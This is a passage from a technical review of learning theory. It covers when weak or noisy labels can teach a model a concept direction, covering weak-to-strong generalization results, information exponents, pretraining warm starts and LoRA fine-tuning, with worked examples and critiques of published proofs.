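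Knowing one direction can make it feasible to recover others. Troiani and colleagues give the example y = z₁² + sign(z₁z₂z₃), which adds a square to a three-way exclusive-or. The square makes v₁ recoverable at a sampling ratio of about 0.575. Once v₁ is known, the remaining problem is a two-way exclusive-or of z₂ and z₃, which has a threshold of π²/4. At d = 4,096, the learner therefore needs about 2,400 samples to find v₁ and about 10,100 to find v₂ and v₃. Without the square, these methods would need more samples than any fixed multiple of d.

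*Sliding Down the Stairs* (Bardone and Goldt, 2024) found a similar effect in a different classification task. Inputs in one class are pure Gaussian noise. Inputs in the other class have extra variance along a direction u, and along another direction v they have the same variance as the noise but a non-Gaussian distribution. A single neuron that uses each sample once can find u with about d log²d samples, but needs at least about d³ to find v on its own. If the hidden variables that generate the two features are positively correlated, about d log²d samples are enough to find both.

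The correlation has to be between the hidden variables; tilting the directions u and v towards each other doesn't help. In a two-layer network with 128 inputs, correlated variables cut the time to start learning the non-Gaussian feature from about a million steps to about ten thousand. The learning curve was also smooth, without the long plateaus that appeared with independent variables, so it looked more like training on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. Correlated features may be one reason real networks learn complicated patterns faster than the worst-case exponents suggest. The same mechanism could lead a learner towards the wrong concept if an easy feature correlates with it.

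### Which concepts might be like this

Labels may carry no average signal along any concept that depends on the strength of a feature rather than its sign. If a model represents political leaning as a direction from left to right, "politically extreme" corresponds to a large projection of either sign. If it represents truth as a direction, "the model is unsure" may correspond to a projection near zero. Concepts about agreement resemble exclusive-or. For example, whether an answer agrees with the user's opinion depends on both the answer's position and the user's, and neither predicts it alone.

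Truth may be an example of such a concept in early layers, where Poulis and colleagues' probes for affirmative statements classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. In a balanced mixture of affirmative and negated statements, the average signal along the probe's direction would largely cancel. The truth label would then be close to an exclusive-or of "the sentence contains a negation" and "the sentence would be true without it".

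Middle layers, where one probe worked for both kinds of statement, seem to turn this exclusive-or into a direction, but not every network does. Cranston, Kemp and colleagues (2026), in *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data*, pass four clusters of inputs with exclusive-or labels through one hidden layer and examine the similarity matrix of the resulting features. The matrix doesn't use the labels, so this tests whether the concept has become prominent by itself:

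| Hidden weights | Cluster separation | Samples n | Outlier eigenvector aligned with the labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fixed | Proportional to d | No |
| Random | Squared separation grows like √n | Proportional to d | Yes |
| Pretrained | Fixed | Proportional to d | Yes |
| Random | Fixed | Proportional to d² | Yes |

Each "yes" also requires the signal to be above a BBP-type threshold and the activation function to have a quadratic component. With tanh, which has none, the labels never appear in the outliers. The first row has outliers, but their eigenvectors reflect which cluster an input belongs to and don't line up with the labels. Pretrained weights can produce that alignment because they already favour a useful direction.

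A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks a concept. The analyst can also compare the covariances of the two label groups, or probe a later layer. The thresholds above assume equal variance in every direction, which real activations don't have, so it is best to rescale them first.

Real concepts are also unlikely to be perfectly symmetric. If the centre of the median label is off by a tenth of a standard deviation, the label gains a small average signal and the threshold formally disappears. But with 4,096 clean labels, averaging reaches an overlap of only 0.09, so recovery would still be almost undetectable in an experiment until the label-weighted covariance passes its own threshold.

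## Can labels from a weaker model that is barely better than guessing teach the right concept?

In a linear model, a weak teacher's labels can teach a student the right concept if the concept varies much more in the student's features than the teacher's errors do. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves that the student's accuracy can then approach 100% while the teacher's falls towards 50%.

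Unlike random label flips, a weak model's errors depend on the input. In Wu and Sahai's setting, the student also has every feature it would need to copy those errors exactly.

### Strong and weak features

Let n be the number of correct labels available to train the teacher. The strong model represents each example by Gaussian features with only two levels of variance, which three exponents determine:

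- d = n^p is the total number of features. Since p > 1, there are far more features than labels.
- s = n^r is the number of "favoured" features, which have the higher variance. Since r < 1, there are few of them.
- a = n^(−q) is the favoured features' share of the total variance.

The total variance is d, so each favoured feature has variance λ = ad/s = n^(p−q−r), and every other feature has variance close to 1. In this model, q + r < p, so λ grows with n. The covariance is like the one in the running example, but with s equally strong spikes instead of one. The true label is the sign of one favoured feature, which is the concept.

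The weak model has the same structure with exponents of its own. Its favoured features are a subset of the strong model's favoured ones, its other features are a subset of the strong model's others, and the concept is favoured in both. The weak model is worse because the concept stands out less. With n = 1,000, one case looks like this:

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents (p, q, r) | (1.8, 0.9, 0.3) | (1.7, 1.2, 0.3) |
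| Features | 251,000 | 126,000 |
| Favoured features | 8 | 8 |
| Variance of a favoured feature | 63 | 4 |
| Favoured share of the variance | 0.2% | 0.025% |

### The theorem

The weak model trains on the n correct labels and then labels n^u new examples, with u > 1. The strong model trains only on those weak labels.

Both use the minimum-norm classifier, the shortest weight vector that reproduces every training label. Gradient descent on a linear model finds this classifier when the weights start at zero. The student therefore fits all the weak labels, including the wrong ones. Statisticians call it benign overfitting when a classifier fits wrong labels and still predicts well on new examples.

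As n grows, the published theorem gives two phases. The student's error goes to 0 if

u > q_weak + r_weak − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r)),

and to 1/2 if u is smaller. The teacher's own error goes to 1/2 if p_weak + 1 < 2(q_weak + r_weak). The theorem also assumes that q_weak + r_weak > 1, that u < q + r, and that u < (p + 1 + q + r − q_weak − r_weak)/2.

In the example, 1 − r is 0.7 and p + 1 − 2(q + r) is 0.4. The threshold is therefore u = 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, or about 2,000 weak labels. The student would need only about n^0.6, or 63, correct labels. The theorem covers this example up to u = 1.2, or about 4,000 weak labels.

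These formulas all drop constant factors, so the label counts are only illustrations and the scaling matters more. If n grows tenfold, the threshold grows about 13-fold for weak labels and fourfold for correct ones.

The description "barely better than guessing" also applies only in the limit of large n. A rough calculation that keeps the constants puts the teacher's accuracy at about 59% when n = 1,000 and 53% when n = 1 million.

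Here, giving the 1,000 correct labels directly to the student would clearly be better. But Wu and Sahai show that for some other exponents, the strong model fails with n correct labels and succeeds with n^u weak labels.

### Why the teacher's errors cancel

Let X be the d × N matrix of the student's N = n^u activations and ỹ the vector of weak labels. The minimum-norm weights are X(XᵀX)⁻¹ỹ. Because there are far more features than examples, any two activations are nearly perpendicular and all have nearly the same length. XᵀX is therefore close to d times the identity matrix, and the weights are close to Xỹ/d, which is the averaging estimator again.

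Let ρ be the correlation between the teacher's output and the concept. The labels match the sign of the concept slightly more often than not, so when we multiply each label by the concept's feature value and sum over N examples, the total grows in proportion to ρN. The labels match the sign of any other feature at close to the chance rate, so its sum is only about √N in size, with a random sign.

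The student's output depends on each of these sums multiplied by the variance of the feature. The concept contributes about λρN, the other favoured features together about λ√(sN), and the rest about √(dN). For the student to succeed, both squared signal-to-noise ratios must grow:

ρ²N/s and ρ²λ²N/d.

These conditions produce the two terms in the minimum, 1 − r and p + 1 − 2(q + r). In the example, the teacher spreads most of its errors over 126,000 features, and the student gives each of them little weight. The concept is one of only eight features with a large variance, so the student gives its small sum much more weight.

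The teacher's errors therefore multiply the number of labels needed by 1/ρ², just as random flips multiply it by 1/b². In the published proof, ρ² = n^(1 − q_weak − r_weak), which is 1/32 in the example, so the number of labels needed rises from 63 to about 2,000.

That value of ρ is probably too low. A feature's influence on a classifier's output is its weight times its standard deviation, but the proof uses the weights alone as the direction that determines the weak labels. Including the standard deviations changes the q_weak + r_weak term in the threshold to 2(q_weak + r_weak) − p_weak, which is smaller. In the example, the threshold drops from 1.1 to 0.9, or about 500 labels.

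The success half of the theorem still holds, since extra labels do no harm within the range the theorem covers. The failure half is doubtful, because the student may succeed with fewer labels than the published threshold. Wu and Sahai's simulations can't settle this because, in the settings they simulated, the two formulas either give the same threshold or both give thresholds below the label counts tested.

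### Good predictions from a poor direction

PCA could not find the concept here without labels. The eight favoured features have equal variance, so PCA could at most find the space they span. Wu and Sahai point out that it fails to recover even that space when u < q + r.

The earlier formula for PCA's overlap shows why. With α = N/d very small and αλ² large, it becomes approximately

c² = αλ/(1 + αλ).

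Here αλ = n^(u−q−r), which goes to zero when u < q + r. The favoured eigenvalues separate from the bulk much earlier, at αλ² = 1 (about 63 activations), but each of their eigenvectors is mostly noise from the 251,000 other features.

The squared overlap between the student's weight vector and the concept direction is at most of order αλ, so it also goes to zero, even as the student's accuracy approaches 100%. The concept's large variance makes up for the small overlap, as a large distance between the clusters does in the running example.

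The theorem is therefore about predictions. A researcher who wanted the direction itself, for example to add it to activations as Marks and Tegmark did, would get a vector that is mostly noise. The overlap approaches 1 only after each weight is multiplied by its feature's standard deviation.

### Why a sharp threshold looks smooth in practice

For a fixed n, nothing special happens at the threshold. In the example, a rough calculation with the constants included gives these accuracies for a student whose teacher is 59% accurate:

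| Weak labels | Minimum-norm classifier | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 65% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 71% |
| 2,000 | 71% | 77% |
| 4,000 | 72% | 82% |

Wu and Sahai's simulations look similar. They trained the teacher on 50 correct labels and the student on 50 to about 160 of the teacher's labels. The student's accuracy rose gradually, and averaging did significantly better than the minimum-norm classifier.

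The jump appears only in the exponents. The accuracy is 1/2 + arctan(R)/π, where R is the signal-to-noise ratio, and R² grows roughly in proportion to the number of labels. If the threshold is n^u* labels, then R² is about n^(u−u*), which goes to zero or infinity as n grows unless u is exactly u*. With all constants set to 1, the accuracy for label counts n^0.2 times below and above the threshold is:

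| n | n^0.2 | Below the threshold | At the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| 1 million | 16 | 58% | 75% | 92% |
| 1 trillion | 250 | 52% | 75% | 98% |

The step is not very steep even when n is a trillion. The table also compares label counts that differ by a growing factor, so part of the sharpening comes from the theorem's measure of the number of labels.

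This also explains how the result is consistent with the smooth recovery found earlier for noisy labels. In that setting, the sampling ratio n/d, the label signal and the cluster separation all stayed fixed as the dimension grew, so the signal-to-noise ratio did too. In Wu and Sahai's model, ρ and N/d shrink while λ grows, each as a different power of n. The BBP transition is a different kind of threshold because it occurs at a fixed sampling ratio.

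### When the student copies its teacher

The favourable result requires fewer weak labels than features. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate its teacher once the labels far outnumber the features.

In the running example, suppose the teacher's direction has an overlap of 0.1 with v at ‖μ‖ = 1, which makes the teacher 54% accurate, and it labels an unlimited number of activations. Multiplying each activation by its label and averaging the results gives approximately the covariance matrix times the teacher's direction. The variance is 2 along v and 1 elsewhere, so the part along v doubles relative to the rest. The student therefore has an overlap of 0.20 with v and is 58% accurate.

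An unpenalized least-squares fit also multiplies this average by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which cancels the doubling and returns almost exactly the teacher's direction. When there are far fewer labels than features, the minimum-norm classifier can't cancel the weighting this way, so it behaves more like averaging.

Imitation could also happen with fewer labels than features. Wu and Sahai expect this, but do not prove it, when a third group of features has intermediate variance in the strong model and the weak classifier puts most of its weight on that group. The teacher's errors would then depend on a feature that the student also learns easily.

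The concept must also line up with a top eigenvector of the strong model's covariance. Wu and Sahai argue that otherwise the strong model's accuracy can't approach 100%, and they concede that real concepts rarely meet this condition. Suppose that, after rescaling every feature to variance 1, the favoured features account for 80% of the squared length of the concept direction. The strong model would then learn that part and miss the rest, and its accuracy would level off at about 85%.

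Wu and Sahai suggest that the theory might apply to linear probes on a language model's activations, and to fine-tuning that changes the weights so little that the model behaves like a linear one. The theory would apply to a probe with 4,096 features only if the probe is trained on far fewer than 4,096 labels.

### Neighbouring examples with correct labels

Burns and colleagues had already reported this effect in language models, and other theories explain it with different assumptions. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) assumes that wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. It doesn't need Gaussian features or a linear model. A student that usually gives neighbours the same answer can't repeat the teacher's mistake on one example without also being wrong on many of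 its neighbours.

They measure this with an expansion constant E. Roughly, if the student is right on some share of the correctly labelled examples, the neighbours of those examples must make up at least E times that share of the wrongly labelled ones. Let e be the teacher's error rate within a class, and D the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, and under some limits on D, the student's error is at most

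D + e(1 − 1.5E).

With e = D = 10% and E = 1, the bound is 5%.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Their teacher was a rule that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and gave no label otherwise. The student was a linear classifier on sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a pretrained language model. The worst result in five runs was:

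| True sentiment | Estimated expansion E | Teacher's error | Student's error | Theoretical bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 37% |

The student corrected the teacher's errors in the class with high expansion but not in the class with lower expansion, though two classes are very little evidence. On reviews that the rule left unlabelled, the student's error rates were 16% and 29%, so it had learned more than the words "incredible" and "horrible". By contrast, a student that sees only word counts could copy the rule by putting all its weight on those two words.

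*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory and identifies one source of useful neighbours. Some examples contain both an easy pattern that the teacher recognizes and a hard one that only the student can use. The teacher labels these examples correctly because of the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from them.

### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

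Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the improvement to something measurable without true labels. They call the student's mean squared disagreement with the teacher the misfit, and prove that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

If the teacher's mean squared error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

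The proof is geometric. The student is the function closest to the teacher within a convex set, which is a set that contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Linear functions of fixed features form such a set. If the true function is also in the set, the lines from the student to the teacher and from the student to the true function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

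The guarantee depends on the assumption that the student's features can express the truth. If they can't, the student may disagree with the teacher because it can't represent something the teacher gets right. Charikar and colleagues add error terms to account for this and for finite samples. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

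This theory guarantees no improvement over the teacher in Wu and Sahai's setting. Their student can express the teacher's function exactly, so with unlimited weak labels the best fit is the teacher's own function, and the misfit is zero. The student does better than the teacher only because it has too few labels to recover that function. It fits every weak label in its training set but disagrees with the teacher on new examples.

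*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a more general condition for such cases. The weak model's main directions miss part of the true labels. If the strong model's main directions also capture little of that part, the student can generalize well no matter how closely it fits the weak labels.

### Filtering by variance and stopping early

The remaining theories are closest to Wu and Sahai's because they also rely on differences in variance between directions. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The teacher has a limited number of neurons, and the student has infinitely many. The teacher learns the true function with errors that come only from its limited size.

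The student then follows the teacher's outputs by gradient descent. After training for a time t, it has reproduced a fraction

1 − exp(−ψt)

of the teacher's component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue ψ. Early in training this is close to ψt, so the student weights each component by its variance, as averaging does. Late in training it is close to 1 for every component, and the student copies the teacher. Stopping at the right time keeps the components that contain the target and leaves out most of the teacher's errors.

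Oliveira and Paquette measure squared error on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. Their calculation shows that the student's error can't fall below the order of the square of the teacher's error, whatever the activation function or target. If the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's could be as low as 0.01, up to a constant factor.

Squaring the teacher's error barely reduces it if the teacher has learned almost nothing. When the teacher's error is 0.99, the student's is at least 0.98. Wu and Sahai's student can still succeed with such a teacher because classification depends only on the sign of the output, and a very small output can have the right sign. Oliveira and Paquette's results for the ReLU activation function, which sets negative inputs to zero, also assume that the features behave like Gaussian ones. Their simulations support this assumption but don't prove it.

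An explicit penalty can serve the same purpose as early stopping. Oliveira and Paquette cite work by Moniri and Hassani showing that a student in ridge regression can beat its teacher by using a better penalty. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) goes further and shows that training on a teacher's labels can make error fall faster as the amount of data grows.

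*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of filtering to explain both weak-to-strong generalization and ordinary distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. The paper analyzes linear regression trained by stochastic gradient descent, with each example used once. The teacher learns from noisy labels, and the student then learns from the teacher's outputs on separate data. Training fits high-variance directions quickly and barely changes the weights in low-variance ones.

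A strong student can therefore filter out noise that the teacher picked up during training. In ordinary distillation, the teacher instead helps the student learn low-variance directions that it couldn't have separated from noise in the original data. Wu and colleagues divide the student's error into a mismatch between the two models' features, noise inherited from the teacher, and the student's own training error. Filtering reduces only the inherited noise, so a student whose features don't contain the concept will still miss it.

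## What must pretraining supply before fine-tuning on weak labels can work?

How much pretraining must supply depends on the concept. If the labels carry an average signal along the concept direction, as in the running example, fine-tuning can start from a random direction. If the concept has an information exponent of 3 or more, the labels correlate with neither the projection onto the concept direction nor its square. Ordinary gradient descent then makes almost no progress from a random start without an enormous number of labels, so pretraining has to supply a warm start, meaning a direction already correlated with the concept direction.

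### Why a random start makes no progress

A random start has an overlap of only about 1/√d because the d squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average.

Suppose we train online, taking one step of size η/d for each new example. Ignoring constant factors, two effects compete:

- For a concept with exponent k, the average gradient increases an overlap of c by (η/d)c^(k−1) per step. Over αd steps, the increase is αηc^(k−1).
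- Each step also adds noise in all d dimensions, which turns the estimate away from v. Over αd steps, this removes a fraction αη² of the overlap, so αη² can't be much above 1.

The overlap doubles once αηc^(k−1) reaches c. With the largest allowed step, η = 1/√α, this takes about

n = d / c^(2(k−2))

labels. At exponent 3, a random start therefore needs about d² labels. Later doublings are faster because c is larger.

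Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Pre-training and Transfer Learning via Single-Index Models*, proved that training from a random start fails with far fewer than d² labels. The learned direction's overlap with the concept direction goes to zero as d grows, even when the labels are correct apart from random noise and the activations have a spike that overlaps with the concept direction.

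They also proved that a warm start helps. If training on a related task leaves the model with an overlap of c, slightly more labels than the formula gives are enough, provided the activations have equal variance in every direction. At d = 4,096, the formula gives:

| Starting overlap | Labels for exponent 3 | Labels for exponent 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 (random) | 17 million | 69 billion |
| 1/8 | 262,000 | 17 million |
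| 1/2 | 16,000 | 66,000 |

For exponent 2, a warm start reduces the number of labels needed by only a logarithmic factor, and for exponent 1 it doesn't change how that number grows with d.

### When training pushes the overlap back to zero

A spike in the activations can supply the warm start. Jones-McCormick and colleagues proved that if the spike is close enough to the concept direction, recovery needs only slightly more than order-d unlabelled activations for PCA and slightly more than order-d labels for training. But if training starts from a random direction, the same spike can prevent recovery however many labels there are.

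Their simulations include a case that we can work out by hand. The label is z³ − 3z, where z is the projection onto v, and the activations have a spike of strength λ = 0.5 exactly along v. The student applies the same function to its own projection and minimizes the squared error. At overlap c, its average error is

29.6 + 9c² − 47.3c³ + 6.8c⁴ + 1.9c⁶.

As the overlap c increases from zero, the error rises until c is about 0.13, then falls to zero at c = 1. A small overlap makes the student's projections vary more. This makes its outputs larger, which adds more error than the slightly better match with the labels removes. Gradient descent that starts with an overlap below about 0.13 therefore moves it back towards zero. A random start in 4,096 dimensions has an overlap far below this threshold, and the starting overlap of 0.1 that Jones-McCormick and colleagues chose for their simulation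 is also below it.

The training method causes the failure, since the labels contain plenty of information. At variance 1, z³ − 3z is uncorrelated with z, but the spike raises the variance of z to 1.5, which makes them correlated. Averaging label times activation would reach a squared overlap of one half with about five labels per dimension. Changing the gradient steps can also help. Jones-McCormick and colleagues note that Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues removed a similar trap by preconditioning, which rescales the gradient to account for the unequal variances. Waber, in *Fundamental Limits of Learning Single-Index Models under Structured Data*, also studies preconditioning for spiked data.

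### A region where the loss pulls inward

Yao and colleagues build on this work to explain weak-to-strong generalization. They model pretraining as PCA on activations with a spike of strength λ along a pretraining direction, whose overlap with the concept direction v is ρ. A weak supervisor labels each activation x with f(v_weak·x), where f is a known function and v_weak partly overlaps with v. The student starts from PCA's top eigenvector, uses the weak labels to choose its sign, and then trains online on more weak labels.

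They prove that there is a region around v, containing every unit vector w whose overlap with v is at least some number τ, in which

(gradient at w)·(w − v) ≥ κ‖w − v‖² − β‖w − v‖.

When the left side is positive, a small gradient step brings w closer to v. The number κ measures how strongly the loss with correct labels curves upwards around v, and β bounds how much the weak labels change the gradient. The pull towards v is therefore guaranteed to exceed the effect of the weak labels as long as w is farther than β/κ from v. Since τ doesn't depend on d, a warm start can lie inside this region while a random start in high dimensions lies outside it.

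The theorem needs four conditions, where V is the average squared length of a gradient divided by d:

| Condition | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable spike | αλ² > (1 + τ²)/(1 − τ²) | PCA finds the pretraining direction accurately |
| Alignment with the task | ρ√((αλ² − 1)/(αλ² + 1)) > τ | The student starts inside the region |
| Bounded supervisor bias | β ≤ κ√((1 − τ)/2) | The inward pull is at least twice the bias at the edge |
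| Small step size | η < κ(1 − τ)/(7V) | Noise doesn't push the student out |

The first two conditions use an incorrect formula for the squared overlap between PCA's estimate and the spike. Yao and colleagues use (αλ² − 1)/(αλ² + 1), but the standard formula has αλ² + λ in the denominator. The two agree only at λ = 1. At twice the BBP threshold, where αλ² = 2, their formula gives an overlap of 0.58 for every λ, while the standard one gives 0.67 at λ = 0.25 and 0.41 at λ = 4. For strong spikes, a start outside the region can therefore satisfy their conditions. The corrected first condition is αλ² > (1 + λτ²)/(1 − τ²), and the second needs λ instead of 1 in its denominator. The BBP threshold and the rest of the argument stay the same.

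### What the error bound guarantees

Under these conditions, after αd training steps the average squared distance ‖w − v‖² is at most

e^(−αηκ)(2 − 2τ) + (1 − e^(−αηκ))(7ηV/κ + 2β²/κ²),

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. The first part is the error at the edge of the region, which fades during training. The second is a floor. Smaller steps reduce 7ηV/κ, but only a better supervisor reduces 2β²/κ². Squared distance equals 2 − 2c, so a floor of 0.2 would guarantee an overlap of about 0.9 in the long run.

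The bound does not show that training on weak labels makes the student better than its supervisor. The gradient under weak labels is zero at v_weak, because the student there reproduces every weak label. Let D be the distance between v_weak and v. If v_weak lies inside the region, the inequality at w = v_weak becomes 0 ≥ κD² − βD, so β/κ is at least D. The floor is then at least 2D², twice the supervisor's squared distance from v.

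If v_weak lies outside the region, the student ends up closer to v than the supervisor is. But PCA had already put the student closer, and the weak labels had only chosen the sign. In that case the theorem guarantees that fine-tuning doesn't lose the advantage pretraining supplied.

### How large the region is

Yao and colleagues calculated a guaranteed radius for three choices of f, with λ = 0.05:

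| Function f | Guaranteed radius | Overlap needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ReLU | 6.1° | 0.994 |
| Smoothed leaky ReLU, linear part removed | 2.7° | 0.999 |
| tanh, linear part removed | 0.6° | 0.99995 |

Only the tanh example has the information exponent of at least 3 that the theory requires. ReLU has exponent 1, and the leaky version has exponent 2 because it still correlates with z² − 1. Even the largest radius requires a lot of pretraining. With λ = 0.05 in 4,096 dimensions, reaching an overlap of 0.994 takes about 150 million activations according to the standard PCA formula, and the spike would also have to lie almost exactly along the concept.

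These radii are worst-case guarantees. Yao and colleagues write that the region extends to about 50° in simulations, but they did not search for its edge. They fixed ρ at 0.65, which made PCA almost certain to land near 49.5°, the angle whose cosine is 0.65. At that angle, κ was larger than β for the two stronger spikes, but the theorem requires β to be below 0.42κ. The measured pull towards v was also smaller than β at all three spike strengths, for example 0.245 against 0.288 at λ = 15. The student might still move towards v, because β measures the size of the bias and not its direction, but these numbers don't establish a 50° region.

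The training simulations are better evidence. They used 200 dimensions, λ = 15 and a supervisor with an overlap of 0.5. At suitable step sizes, a student that started at ρ = 0.4, worse than its supervisor, ended up better than it, but one that started at 0.1 did not catch up within 2,000 steps. Students that started at 0.7 or more improved quickly and then slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's error, so it matters when training stops. Step sizes above about 0.01 destroyed the overlap wherever the student started.

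As before, the labels in these simulations were z³ − 3z and the spike gave them an average linear signal, so the concept could have been recovered by averaging, without a warm start.

### Checkpoints from pretraining

Yao and colleagues also tested how weak-to-strong generalization develops during real pretraining. Their students were checkpoints saved during pretraining, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, another open language model, and the supervisors were Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. The task was to predict which of two answers people or an AI system had preferred, using one dataset about helpfulness (HH-RLHF) and one about harmlessness (CAI-Harmless). Each student trained for one pass over 4,000 weakly labelled examples and was tested on another 4,000 examples.

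Both models showed a similar pattern on both datasets. Students from the earliest checkpoints did poorly, and later ones did progressively better until accuracy levelled off and fluctuated. For Pythia, weak-to-strong generalization essentially failed during roughly the first 15 checkpoints. These cover less than 3% of pretraining, because Pythia's checkpoints are at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps.

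Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition, but a progressive rise doesn't justify the term, because any smooth curve that starts below the supervisor's accuracy and ends above it must cross it. A rise that gets steeper as models get wider would be evidence for a phase transition, but they tested only one student size in each family.

The experiment may also test a different mechanism from the one in the theory. The paper describes the student as a linear output layer on top of a frozen model. Training such a layer is a convex problem, so a bad starting point can't cause it to get stuck. If early checkpoints fail, it is more likely because their activations don't yet contain a direction that predicts the preferences well. Both models have 4,096-dimensional activations, so 4,000 labels give a sampling ratio of about 1, where weak directions are hard to estimate.

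To see whether linear structure explained the improvement, Yao and colleagues trained probes on correct labels, using the last layer of each checkpoint. They then measured how much of the variation in weak-to-strong accuracy the probe accuracy could explain (R²) over the first 50 checkpoints, and did the same with the model's ordinary evaluation loss:

| Student and dataset | R² with probe accuracy | R² with evaluation loss |
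|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Probe accuracy was the better predictor in three of the four settings. Some correlation is unsurprising, because both accuracies rise early in pretraining. If the student is a linear layer on a frozen model, it is also nearly the same classifier as the probe, trained on worse labels. The correlation is still useful in practice because training a probe takes much less compute than fine-tuning, although the probe needs some correct labels.

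### Knowing the right subspace

Pretraining can also help by narrowing the search for the concept direction. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Awano and Suzuki assume that the strong model has access to an s-dimensional subspace that contains the concept direction, but not to the direction itself. They prove that the strong model can then learn the direction from about s^(3/2) examples, whatever the full dimension d.

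A random start inside the s-dimensional subspace has an overlap of 1/√s with the concept direction instead of 1/√d, and inputs confined to the subspace add noise in only s dimensions. With s = 64 and d = 4,096, the starting overlap is 1/8 instead of 1/64, and training needs about s^(3/2) = 512 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Any method needs on the order of d examples when inputs vary in all d dimensions, so the subspace reduces the number needed as long as s is below d^(2/3), which is 256 here.

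The student also transforms the supervisor's outputs nonlinearly. For the functions that Awano and Suzuki consider, which treat z and −z alike, this lowers the effective exponent to 2, so on the order of s examples would normally be enough. The extra factor of √s comes from occasional inputs outside the subspace, which can move the weights far in a single step. The proof uses much smaller steps to limit these jumps.

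The supervisor in this theorem is weak only in that it is a small network trained for one task. Its neurons must already overlap with the concept direction by at least about 1 − 1/√s, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student gets any closer. The student surpasses its supervisor by learning the same direction while keeping its existing ability on other tasks. The result therefore shows how pretraining can reduce the number of labels needed, but gives little evidence about whether fine-tuning can tolerate bad labels.

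In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, suitable neurons in the weak-to-strong student reached an overlap of about 0.95 with the target direction within 10,000 steps, and neurons for a related second task kept their own direction. With ordinary fine-tuning on the target task's true outputs, the target neurons had not converged after 20 million steps, and the second task's neurons had turned towards the target, to an overlap of about 0.8. The two runs differed in their inputs as well as their labels, since most of the weak-to-strong student's inputs came from the right subspace, while the fine-tuned student's came from all 1,024 dimensions.

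### When more pretraining slows fine-tuning

A better pretrained starting point doesn't always make fine-tuning faster. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier, 2026) analyzes low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This common method freezes a pretrained weight matrix and trains only a small correction, the product of two thin matrices.

In their model, the target is a function of v·x, and the student applies a function to (pv + ua)·x. The pretrained part is pv, where p is between 0 and 1, and the trainable correction is a number u times a unit vector a. Both u and the overlap a·v start at around 1/√d. In the linear case, the average squared error is

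(1 − p)² − 2(1 − p)u(a·v) + u².

The gradient that turns a towards v is proportional to (1 − p)u, and the signal that makes u grow is proportional to (1 − p)(a·v). Each of these small numbers therefore needs the other in order to grow, and a larger p weakens both signals. Their formula for the time to leave this slow phase gives:

| Pretrained strength p | Error before fine-tuning | Time to leave the slow phase, relative to p near 0 |
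|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 62 |

The strongly pretrained student is slow to remove its last 1% of error, but it starts with far less error than the others. The low-rank method causes the slowdown. If we trained all the weights directly, the error in this linear case would shrink at the same rate for every p. In this version of the model, the pretrained weights already point exactly along v but are too short, so a true/false classifier that uses only the sign of the output would need no fine-tuning.

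Nonlinear targets can pose a worse obstacle at intermediate strengths. With the function z³ − 3z, increasing the weight along v from zero first raises the error and then lowers it, much as in the trap that Jones-McCormick and colleagues found. The error peaks at p = 0.32, where the slope is zero and the predicted time becomes infinite. Nwemadji and colleagues show that training first on squared labels and then on the original ones avoids this obstacle.

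*High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) calculates test errors for a rank-one correction to a single attention layer. In this model, pretraining affects fine-tuning only through an effective noise term.

Nwemadji and colleagues also fine-tuned small vision transformers with LoRA, using checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. All the labels were correct, and every run lasted 100 epochs:

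| Pretraining task → new task | Checkpoint | Accuracy on pretraining task | Accuracy on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters → clothing | 2 | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Letters → clothing | 5 | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| Letters → clothing | 100 | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| Objects → house numbers | 50 | 73.1% | 40.3% |
| Objects → house numbers | 100 | 75.3% | 37.5% |
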